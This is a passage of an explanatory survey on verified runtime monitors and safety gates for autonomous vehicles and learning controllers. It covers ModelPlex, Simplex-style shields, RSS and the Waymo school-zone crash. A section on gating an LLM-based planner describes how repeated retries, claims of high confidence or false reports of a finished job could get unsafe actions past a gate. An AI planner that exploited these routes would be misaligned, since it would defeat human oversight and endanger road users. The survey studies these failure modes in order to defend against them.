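The first network could have avoided all of its crashes by braking. During its training, front cars rarely braked hard and full braking power was always available, although the specification allows less. When training the second network, Prebet and colleagues gave the other cars a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in each control round. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, but the search still found thousands of states from which it crashed, so 1,000 clean runs are weak evidence of safety in rare situations. The table does not show which network is safer, because the number of regions does not measure how often a car would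 meet them, and the second search also covered scenes with up to five cars.

Some of the second network's crashes, 181 with the ordinary driver and 40 with the emergency stop, happened even when the car braked fully, which the proof rules out. They happened because the simulator advances time in coarse steps. With finer steps, full braking no longer led to a crash, but the network's own choices still did in almost all of the same situations.

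### How ModelPlex derives a monitor from the proof

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe in full, turns a proved model into formulas that a computer can evaluate while the machine runs. They compare the state before a step with the state after it. For the crude car, with a plus sign marking the new values and *t* the time since the last decision, the controller monitor is

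*p*⁺ = *p* ∧ *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 ∧ *t*⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and restart the clock. Any program that passes this check in every cycle, including a neural network, has the proved controller's safety guarantee as long as the physical part of the model is correct.

A model monitor also checks the physical part. If the car was moving at −10 m/s for half a second, the model predicts that it moved 5 m. If it moved 7 m, no run of the model matches the measurement and the check fails. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives this as one difference from ordinary Simplex monitors, which check only whether the control actions are safe. The other is that KeYmaera X derives the monitor's formulas and proves them correct, so programmers don't have to guess what to check. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended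 the chain of proofs to the executable program in *VeriPhy* and tested the result on robot hardware.

If a check passes, the proof covers what the machine has just done. It also covers what the machine does next, as long as its behaviour keeps fitting the model. If a check fails, the fallback action takes over.

Prebet and colleagues tested two safeguards built on the controller monitor. One replaces a forbidden action with braking. The other, a shield, picks the permitted action that the network rates highest, which may be to hold the current speed. Each of 1,000 runs started from a state that satisfied the invariant. The front car made an emergency stop, and the controlled car's brakes were at their weakest permitted setting. The first network crashed in 996 of these runs without a safeguard and in none with either one.

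### When reality leaves the model

The monitor can replace a bad command before it reaches the brakes. A departure from the model is harder to handle because it shows up only in the machine's motion, after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) includes a theorem on recovering from such a departure, which requires that the fallback step in where the departure began and that the motion from then on follow the model's equations. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold when the model has just failed a check.

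The 2016 paper's example of a water tank that must not overflow shows how the model monitor can detect a fault too late. The controller measures the level *x* at least every ε seconds and may let in water at any rate up to (*m* − *x*)/ε, where *m* is the tank's capacity. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and contains 8, and the controller measures every 4 seconds. It may then let in up to 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve delivers 0.7, the tank overflows after 2.9 seconds. The monitor correctly detects the fault at the 4-second measurement, after the tank has overflowed.

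Designers can prevent this if they know how wrong the valve can be. If its error never exceeds 0.2 litres per second, a controller that requests at most 0.3 is safe. Mitsch and Platzer therefore claim a provably safe fallback only where the real system can depart from the model by a limited amount; otherwise, the fallback is a best effort.

On the highway, the vulnerable assumption is that the car can always deliver braking of at least *b*. Worn brakes make this false, and the car then starts braking too late, as in the earlier stopping-distance example. While the car cruises, its motion still fits the model because steady driving doesn't depend on the brakes. The model monitor can therefore detect the fault only once the car brakes hard, and the fallback it then triggers is also hard braking, which relies on the same worn brakes.

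The shield in the highway study comes from Justified Speculative Control, which treats a failed model check differently. While the model monitor passes, the method restricts a learning controller to actions proved safe (Fulton and Platzer, 2018, *Safe AI for CPS*). When the monitor fails, the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe, so the controller may take any action. A refined version rewards the controller for returning to situations that fit the model. This had the desired effect in experiments, but it is not guaranteed to work.

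The highway simulator departed from the model so often that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only that the current state satisfies the invariant, and they still had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside them. The runs without a crash are good test evidence that the shield tolerates some mismatch between the model and the simulator, but the theorem applies only to runs that fit the model.

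### Imperfect sensors

The original monitors compare exact values, which no sensor provides. The 2018 paper assumes that each reading is within a known error Δ of the truth. The controller must choose an action that is safe for every possible true value within Δ of the reading. The monitor only has to check that the model allows at least one pair of possible true values, one within Δ of the old reading and one within Δ of the new. The same approach handles imprecise actuators, such as wheels that slip a little, if the designers can bound the difference between the command and its effect.

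Checking only consecutive readings against each other misses slow drift. In the paper's example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of at most 0.1, so two readings can differ by up to 0.2. If the readings are 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, every consecutive pair passes, but no constant speed fits all four because the first and last differ by 0.25.

Mitsch and Platzer solve this with a rolling estimate, the range of true values that fits every reading so far. The first reading puts the speed between 0.4 and 0.6. The second narrows this to 0.45–0.6, and the third to 0.55–0.6. The fourth puts the speed at 0.65 or more, so no speed fits all four readings and the monitor raises the alarm.

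This works because the error is bounded. The theorems assume that sensors always meet their specification, and Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which compares several sensors, to catch those that don't. A camera that misses a pedestrian entirely has no such error bound.

### Proofs that establish nothing

A monitor compares the world with the model's assumptions, but it cannot reveal that those assumptions made the proof worthless. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents safety proofs, accepted by the prover KeYmaera X, for a controller that would hit a stationary obstacle. KeYmaera X works correctly, but each model contains one of two errors.

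Both models include the reasonable assumption that an obstacle never appears too close for the car to stop in time. In the first model, this assumption applies again on every pass through the loop. The controller has a bug. It checks whether the car could hit the obstacle during the next period, but not whether the car could still stop afterwards. Suppose the car is stationary 1 m from an obstacle, the period is 1 second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 3 m/s². Full acceleration would move the car exactly 1 m in that period, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs 0.54 m to stop.

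A crash is now certain if the obstacle stays where it is. But the model excludes obstacles within 0.54 m, so the proof covers only runs in which the obstacle has jumped further away. The car never crashes in those runs, so the proof succeeds. Selvaraj and colleagues call this kind of controller "exploiting".

Their remedy is to add a condition to the proof. In every state that the invariant allows, the assumptions must also allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The original invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, does not meet this condition. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, meets it, but the faulty controller cannot maintain that invariant, so the proof correctly fails.

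In the second model, the designers also assume that the unverified planner never requests an acceleration that would carry the car further in one period than its braking distance. Together, the two assumptions rule out every crash whatever the safety controller does, so the proof doesn't test the controller. Designers can detect this by deleting the controller and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it established nothing about the controller. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model has no runs and every claim about all its runs is trivially true. Showing that at least one safe run exists rules out contradictory assumptions, but not assumptions that prevent every crash by themselves.

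With the bug corrected, the controller passes both tests. The first error can't occur in the highway model because the other car moves according to its own speed and acceleration and can't jump out of the way. Passing the tests shows that a proof depends on the controller and that the modeled obstacle can behave like a real one. The tests do not check whether obstacles on a real road appear only at a safe distance.

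### Several candidate models

If designers do not know which model is right, they can prove a controller safe for each of several. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give the system a set of candidate models, each with a proved controller and both kinds of monitor. In every cycle, the algorithm does three things:

1. It removes every model that cannot explain the last measured step.
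2. It permits only the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. It lets the learning controller choose among those actions.

Suppose a car's brakes deliver an unknown fraction *p* of the commanded deceleration, where *p* is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3, and the strongest command is 10 m/s². Braking fully from 20 m/s, the car would stop in 25, 40 or 67 m, so at first it must leave 67 m. A light tap on the brakes, commanding 1 m/s², slows the car at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 m/s², so its deceleration reveals *p*. If *p* is 0.8, the car can then rely on stopping in 25 m.

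An active version of the algorithm favours actions that help distinguish wrong models from the right one. If every state offers a safe action that distinguishes a wrong model from the right one, the algorithm eventually eliminates the wrong model with probability 1. Designers can enlarge the set of candidate models in advance with automatic changes that carry the safety proof over to the new model, such as adding a disturbance to the equations or making a fixed obstacle move in a circle.

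Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control with an unknown multiplier like *p*. It had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and earned more reward. In a second test, a car crossed an intersection with another car in it and then met a pedestrian who might stay on the pavement or step into a crossing. The algorithm restored the full set of models when it reached the end of the first task. Both tests used simplified simulations with hand-translated monitors, so they support the theory but provide little evidence about real traffic.

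The safety theorem requires the initial set to contain an accurate model. Observations never contradict that model, so the algorithm never removes it, and every permitted action is safe under it. Without an accurate model in the set, an action can be safe under every candidate but dangerous in reality. For example, if the car's true *p* is 0.2, it needs 100 m to stop, but the longest stopping distance under any candidate is 67 m.

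A sudden change has the same effect. Suppose the car has settled on *p* = 0.8 and then drives onto ice, where *p* is 0.3. An obstacle appears 30 m ahead, which is 5 m more than the stopping distance the car calculates. The car brakes fully but slows at only 3 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The model with *p* = 0.3 was in the original set, but the algorithm discarded it on the dry road and has no step for restoring it. Restoring all the models at the first failed check would not help this time, since the car is already braking as hard as it can.

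The first measurement on the ice also eliminates *p* = 0.8 and leaves the set of models empty. The algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, so with no models left it allows every action, including full acceleration. It therefore stops restricting actions when none of its models fits the measurements, for the same logical reason that contradictory assumptions can prove anything. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests falling back on an unverified model at that point, as a last resort.

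The experiments avoided this problem. In the cruise-control test, the multiplier changed only between episodes. The software can recognise when a task ends, but a car gets no comparable signal when the road freezes.

### Bounds that tighten with evidence

A finite list of models is a crude way to describe uncertainty about a number. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, replace it with bounds that the system tightens as it gathers measurements. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command *u* actually accelerates at θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If *B* is the strongest braking command, the train can count on a deceleration of

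(lower bound on θ) × *B* − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose *B* is 1 m/s² and the train travels at 20 m/s. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the train can count on a deceleration of 0.4 m/s² and must begin braking 500 m before its stopping point. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, it can wait until it is 235 m from that point.

The guarantee is probabilistic because noisy measurements can be misleading. The designers set a tolerated probability of failure, such as one in a million, and every new bound uses up part of it. Averaging several readings makes the bounds tighter for the same risk. The software that selects the readings is not allowed to see their values, because it could then keep only the most favourable ones. If the assumptions hold, the probability that the train becomes unsafe at any point in the trip is no higher than the tolerated probability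 of failure.

The assumptions again include a fixed world, in which θ and φ keep the same values throughout, and the bounds only tighten. If wet leaves reduce θ from 0.9 to 0.6, the train needs 364 m to stop and overshoots by almost 130 m. Feng and colleagues allow one kind of variation, in the slope of the track, if the designers supply a limit on how quickly it changes with distance. A bound learned at one point then loosens as the train moves away. Methods for continuing change must also let bounds loosen with time, so designers would need a similar limit on how quickly the brakes or the rails can get worse.

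## An AI planner behind a safety gate that cannot see everything

The highway monitor checked one command at a time and received the other cars' positions from the simulator. A planner built on a large language model can propose dozens of actions and try again after each refusal, and its developers may replace it every few months. The gate, which checks the planner's proposals before they reach the actuators, has only imperfect sensor data about the street. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study when a safety guarantee depends only on the gate, so that engineers can replace the planner without a new proof. They prove two theorems, one about the planner and one about the sensors.

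### Testing proposals one at a time

Many gates run a statistical test on each proposed action, such as a batch of random simulations. Suppose the test wrongly admits 5 per cent of unsafe actions. A planner that keeps proposing until something passes gets a new chance of a wrong admission with every try. If all its proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is

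1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The planner doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen. Retrying is how people normally run such planners.

The probability of at least one error depends on how the errors are related. If they always occur together, for instance when the camera has missed an obstacle and the gate checks every proposal against the same wrong picture, the probability stays at 0.05 however often the planner tries. If they never coincide, it rises to 0.50 after 10 tries and reaches certainty after 20. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related have to assume this second, worst case. They could make the test stricter, allowing a 0.1 per cent error rate for a planner limited to 50 tries, but the gate would have to enforce that limit, and a stricter test also rejects more actions that are safe.

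Testing each proposal several times and taking a majority vote is not a dependable remedy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to select among many AI-generated answers with an imperfect checker, notes that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent. Its formula also shows how much the checker's precision depends on the planner. Suppose only 1 in 100 proposals is safe, and the test passes 95 per cent of safe actions and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. Of 10,000 proposals, it passes 95 safe and 495 unsafe ones, so 84 per cent of those it passes are unsafe. With a better planner, unsafe actions would make up a much smaller share of what the same test passes.

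### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues have the gate calculate a certified set of actions before it checks any proposal. They call an action viable in a given state if taking it keeps the system within its contract and leaves the backup controller able to take over. The gate is setwise sound at level ᾱ if the probability that the certified set contains any nonviable action is at most ᾱ. The planner can then retry any number of times without raising this probability, because retrying doesn't change the set. In the example above, 50 tests, each with a 5 per cent error rate, produce a set with a 92 per cent chance of containing a nonviable action.

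The first part of the separation theorem states that, for a single decision under the worst possible planner, the probability of executing a nonviable proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains a nonviable action. The probability can't be higher, because the machine executes only proposals in the set. A planner that knew the true state of the world and all the sensor noise would reach this limit by picking a nonviable action whenever the set contained one. No real planner knows that much, but the limit still applies to real planners.

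The second part covers a whole trip and needs two main assumptions. The no-bypass assumption is that the machine executes only actions from the certified set and otherwise hands over to the backup controller, and that the planner can neither reach the actuators another way nor influence the set. The design-time assumption is that engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and the backup controller together keep the system within its contract, except with a small probability η. Then, for every planner,

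probability of a violation during the trip ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where ᾱ₁ to ᾱ_T are the setwise risks of the individual decisions. The limit holds even if someone replaces the planner halfway through.

Setwise soundness is necessary and sufficient for a limit on nonviable actions that holds for every planner. It is sufficient for safety only under the two assumptions, and it isn't necessary. A nonviable action lacks a proof that the system can recover, but it may still cause no harm. For example, a car that speeds past a parked van usually hits nobody, even though the van creates a blind spot. A gate that isn't setwise sound therefore won't necessarily cause accidents, but its designers can't use this theorem to promise safety for every planner.

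A planner can also get around the gate through the information it supplies. The gate may safely restrict its certified set to actions the planner suggested, since that only removes options. But skipping the check when the planner reports high confidence would let a bad planner bypass the gate, since it can always report high confidence. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) avoids this in its design for Moon robots with a foundation-model planner. The gate keeps its own record of the world and updates it only from physical measurements, so a planner that hallucinates or falsely reports a job as finished cannot trigger an irreversible action whose preconditions are false. The proof also holds for any planner, but it assumes that the measurements are true and that nothing relevant changes between the last reading and the action. That assumption is more plausible at a work site on the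 Moon than on a city street.

### Adding up the risk

A gate that decides 10 times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. With a setwise risk of one in a million per decision, the probability of a violation in an hour is at most 36,000 × 0.000001 = 3.6 per cent, plus η. The true risk may be far lower, but the theorem guarantees only this limit. Matching the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require a setwise risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.

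Wan and colleagues offer a way to avoid the sum. The gate maintains a region of possible states that contains the true state for the entire trip with probability at least 1 − Γ. It certifies only actions that are viable in every state in the region. If that check is an exact calculation with no random sampling, it adds no risk, and the risk limit for the whole trip is Γ + η. Engineers must make sure that the region covers all the quantities jointly, because the 95 per cent intervals for thirteen independent measurements all contain the true values only 51 per cent of the time.

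Under this scheme, a less precise sensor forces the car to drive more slowly. Take the car from the earlier stopping-distance example, which reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s². If its sensor places an obstacle between 30 and 50 m away, the car must be able to stop within 30 m, which limits it to about 18 m/s. A narrower range of 38 to 42 m would allow about 21 m/s. Both speeds are safe as long as the true distance lies within the stated range.

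### What the guarantee does not cover

The separation theorem covers any change in the planner, including retraining, sabotage and bad decisions on unfamiliar data. Like the basic Simplex guarantee, it does not cover errors in the model of the machine or its surroundings. η is only the risk that remains if the model is right, so if the model doesn't account for worn brakes, the gate could certify speeds from which the car can't stop in time and still report a risk of one in a million.

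A new planner can also change what the car encounters. A bolder one enters denser traffic and provokes different reactions from other drivers, so the gate's region of possible states must stay valid whatever the planner does. Wan and colleagues point out that statistical prediction regions calibrated on one planner's trips do not automatically meet this condition. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), which develops a safety filter for robots that must infer another agent's intent, assumes that applying the filter does not change the distribution of encounters. The inference failed in 475 of its 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 ended unsafely. A planner that more often provoked encounters in which the inference fails would have more accidents with the same filter.

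The theorem also assumes a single gate. If steering and braking had separate gates, for example, engineers would have to redo the risk accounting, because what one gate can infer may depend on what the other does.

### A pedestrian behind a van

So far the gate's setwise risk has been a given number. The second theorem concerns how low this risk can be when the sensors cannot detect everything that matters.

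A car approaches a parked van at 11 m/s. In one situation nobody is behind the van, and keeping that speed is viable. In the other, a child is about to step out 6 m ahead of the car, which needs 13 m to stop. Three numbers describe the gate's position:

- ᾱ is the highest acceptable probability that the certified set contains a nonviable action when the child is there.
- β is the probability that the gate refuses to let the car keep its speed when nobody is there. Its usefulness is 1 − β.
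- δ is the total variation distance between the two situations, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event in the sensor data. It is 0 if the data look the same either way and 1 if they always reveal the child.

By the theorem, ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1 for every possible gate. Suppose δ is 0.05, perhaps because a faint shadow under the van is slightly more common when someone stands behind it. If the designers hold ᾱ to 0.01, the gate can admit 11 m/s at most 1 per cent of the time when the child is there. Because the sensor data differ so little between the two cases, the probability of admitting that speed can be at most 0.05 higher when nobody is there. The gate's usefulness is therefore at most 0.06, which means it must refuse at least 94 per cent of the time on an empty street. For it to admit the speed 90 per cent of the time at the same risk, δ would have to be at least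 0.89.

When δ is 0, the only perfectly safe rule is the most permissive sound guard from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a logical analysis of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system. This guard accepts an observation only if the action is acceptable in every world that could have produced that observation. When the guard refuses, it can truthfully report only that it could not rule out a pedestrian, not that one was present.

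The theorem does not rule out safe driving. Designers can put a fence along the road, which removes the dangerous situation from the model and makes the street more like a semi-closed environment. The car can also take an action that is viable in both situations. If no such action exists, the backup controller takes over.

Designers could also accept some risk deliberately, as human drivers do. The 0.01 in the example is the risk *given that the child is there*. If a child steps out from behind only one van in 100,000, a car that passes every van at 11 m/s will rarely meet one. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their list of options is incomplete for designers who use such a risk budget. But the budget depends on knowing how often children step out, and the figure for an ordinary street could be badly wrong outside a school.

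### Better sensors and probing actions

Better sensors can raise δ. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) locates people hidden between parked cars using radar waves that bend around or bounce off objects, and uses a camera to locate the cars. Roadside sensors can see behind the van directly. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, describes a test track that linked a roadside lidar to a self-driving system, but warns that buildings can block the signal and that delays can make a moving object's reported position out of date. The review concludes that such results do not yet form a complete chain from outside observation to safety-certified control.

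Many learned systems compress their sensor data into a short list of numbers, which can discard useful information, so compression can lower δ but never raise it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three safety filters, each using a different compressed representation and tuned to miss the same share of hazards. The filter whose representation was learned from safety labels alone refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Designers can therefore make a filter more useful without buying a new sensor, if the sensor data already contains the necessary information.

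*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a constructed model of a machine to show that sensors can tell two particular situations apart and still be unable to certify an action as safe. Restarting the machine while hot requires enough clearance between two parts. Sensors that record how the gap varies from place to place can distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one after about eight measurements. But they cannot measure the gap's average width, so no number of these measurements can certify the restart. Shifting 0.23 per cent of the sensing effort to a full scan makes certification possible after 127 measurements. On the street, the gate likewise has to rule out a child at every position from which the car would hit her, not only at the most likely one.

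The car can also act to gain information, for instance by moving towards the centre line to see past the van sooner. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that earlier planners that took future observations into account drove less cautiously but gave no safety guarantee. How much probing can achieve depends on whether the new view contains new information. For sensors with a simple linear response and random noise, Wan, Xie and colleagues show that δ is at most

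√*T* × *s* / 2,

where *T* is the number of readings and *s* is the difference between the two situations in the most informative kind of reading, measured in units of the noise. If *s* is 0.01, 100 readings can raise δ to at most 0.05, and reaching 0.5 takes at least 10,000, or about 17 minutes at 10 readings a second. If no available probe shows any difference, *s* is 0 and waiting doesn't help. Moving to where the car can see behind the van increases *s* itself, which is worth far more than taking extra readings from the same place.

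### Driving more slowly

Slowing down works by making the car's action viable in both situations. At 6 m/s, the car in the example needs only 5.25 m to stop, so it can pass the van without knowing whether a child is there. If the child could step out 2 m ahead, the car would have to slow to just under 3 m/s. Slowing down barely changes δ, apart from giving the sensors more time.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) simulates a car that prefers to drive at 15 m/s approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The car needs 25.5 m to stop from that speed, with braking of 5 m/s² and a 0.2-second delay. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time for one standing beyond the crest. Adding a safety filter prevented the collision, but the filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not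 anything was there. The paper's own planner anticipated the shorter view and slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene. This fits the separation theorem, in which the gate provides the safety and the planner affects only how well the car drives. The guarantee assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users behave within modelled limits.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much approach speed can matter. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue, on the side away from the taxi, and ran into the road between two of the waiting vehicles. The taxi braked but hit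 her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the sensors worked once she was visible, but before that they probably gave the taxi little to distinguish this queue from one with no child behind it.

Waymo compares the result with its model of an attentive human driver, who would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the approach speed as given. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the taxi was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its March report. As a rough calculation from the reported speeds, the distance in which steady braking slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop one travelling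 at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The adjacent school zone, which ended about 40 feet before the crash site, had a 15 mph limit. At that speed, a car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl.

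## Assumptions about other road users: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and online verification

A car's safe speed past a queue of vehicles outside a school depends on what it may assume about people it cannot see. If it must allow for a child running out of every gap at any speed, it can barely move. Visible road users pose the same problem, since any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line. A safety proof for ordinary traffic therefore has to assume limits on what other people will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets numerical limits, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead, and derives driving rules from them. Online verification runs while the car is driving. It computes everywhere that other road users could lawfully go in the next few seconds and checks the car's plans against all of those places.

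### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced RSS at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance systems. They begin by giving up a promise that no car could keep. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with others on every side, cannot stop them from hitting it, and avoiding such positions would mean staying in the car park. RSS promises only that the car will not *cause* a crash. It is based on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others, and it turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

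1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on priority when another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, as long as doing so does not lead to a different one.

For the first rule, take a rear car at speed *v*₁ following a front car at speed *v*₂. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, *B*. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and may be accelerating at up to *a* in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which is lower than *B*. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least

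*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while it responds, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

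If the front car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops at once, its 25 m braking distance drops out of the calculation, and the rear car needs a gap of about 65 m. With the 40 m that RSS requires, the rear car can hit the wreck at about 14 m/s. It has still met its obligations under the contract, because the front car slowed down faster than the 8 m/s² that the contract assumes. In practice the rear car might avoid the crash, since it would stop in 35 m if it held its speed while responding and then braked at 8 m/s², but the guarantee cannot assume that it will.

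### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than *d*. For the next ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response.

The proof is by induction. A car may start driving only when the gap is safe, and it cannot hit the car ahead without the gap first becoming unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response leads to a safe gap or a standstill, and there is no collision on the way because *d* was calculated for this case. A car at a standstill waits until the gap is safe. In both cases the gap becomes safe again without a collision, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rules for driving along a lane and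 proves the absence of collisions in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the highway controller.

The highway theorems did not cover a car with traffic both ahead and behind, because one fallback was to brake and the other to accelerate. RSS avoids this conflict by never requiring a car to speed up for someone behind it. Along a lane, every neighbour therefore imposes only an upper limit on the car's acceleration. The car can calculate each limit separately and obey the lowest, which satisfies them all. The drawback is that the basic rules do not require a car to escape from a driver who is about to run into it. The fifth rule does, but only if the escape manoeuvre breaks none of the car's obligations to anyone else.

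A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. The situation is dangerous only when both the lengthways and sideways distances are too short, since two cars cannot collide otherwise. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways movement should stop. If one car is catching up with another in the same lane, the rear car should brake.

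At junctions, a car with priority may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. But if another car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a car with a green light and enough room to stop must brake for it.

### Pedestrians and hidden areas

RSS treats pedestrians much like cars, but with different parameter values. Each pedestrian has a set of possible paths and a priority that depends on the type of road. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and one who is standing still might set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian could cover 0.5 m before stopping again, so the car must always be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, the same calculation gives about 5 m, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 15 m. If the car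 enters the runner's path from more than the required distance away and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible for the collision.

On other roads the car has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If they step out later, the car is not responsible for hitting them.

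For hidden areas, RSS lets designers limit the speed that a car must assume for road users it cannot see, and calls anything faster unreasonable. Without such a limit, a car that assumed the worst everywhere it could not see could never pull out of a side street beside a building, because a vehicle behind the building might be approaching at any speed. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the approaching car assume that the child will not cut in front of it. Under that assumption, the car in the parked-van example could keep driving at 11 m/s, hit the child and still have followed the rules.

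The limits can vary by location, so a regulator could make cars allow for running children beside a school, as in the Santa Monica crash, without slowing traffic elsewhere. But someone has to choose the limits, and the proof is valid even if they choose badly.

RSS also lets a car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. If that driver swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the following car may be unable to avoid hitting it. RSS allowed the following car's assumption, the stationary car was not at fault, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party. They prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules, a result they call "utopia".

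### The dispute over provably safe cars

In 2024, David Manheim used RSS to argue that engineers could build cars with provable safety properties. Manheim proposed a composed controller in which an unverified AI system would drive and simpler verified code would block any command that broke the RSS rules. Engineers would establish the sensors' failure rates by ordinary reliability analysis. Manheim originally wrote that if other cars followed the law, or all cars followed the rules, these cars would only *have* accidents when their sensors were wrong.

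One critic called this an obvious falsehood. Even with perfect sensors, a car might brake too late because the road is more slippery than it estimates. Its software might misread the layout of the road, or an obstruction might force it to leave the marked lanes for a few metres. The critic also objected that RSS did not mention pedestrians and that its definitions were far too simple to describe real driving.

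The 2017 paper has a section on pedestrians, so the objection about them was wrong as first stated. After Manheim pointed this out, the critic replied that the section is cursory and assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, which real ones often do not. That reply is partly right. RSS requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who steps out unlawfully at a safe distance, but it gives no guarantee for one who steps out closer than that.

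Slippery roads are a real problem for RSS, which allows different braking figures for wet or icy roads but relies on the car to know which figure applies. In the example above, suppose the rear car's tyres can deliver only 3 m/s² and the front car, on a dry patch, still brakes at 8 m/s². The required following distance rises from 40 m to 59 m. A car that stays 40 m behind can hit the front car at 10.5 m/s, even if every sensor reading of distance and speed was correct. Manheim answered that braking on slippery roads belongs to conventional safety analysis, with its own failure rates. That division is reasonable, but it makes the original sentence false, because an error in the braking estimate is not a sensor fault.

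Manheim corrected the post to say that the cars would only *cause* accidents if their sensors were wrong, excluding pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes. A commenter suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", and Manheim changed the title to match. This left a much narrower claim, that proofs can be useful for physical machines among people if someone first defines responsible behaviour. Manheim also granted that safety in an open world cannot be proved in general, but held that this did not affect the limited goal of a car that causes no accidents.

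Two further objections also apply to the narrower claim. One commenter doubted that a gate could be both provable and permissive enough for the car to drive well. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part but thought it solvable. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on ice if the city should have salted the road. Under RSS, the blame falls on whoever failed to make the proper response, but courts and the public need not accept that definition of blame.

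### Predicting everything that is lawful

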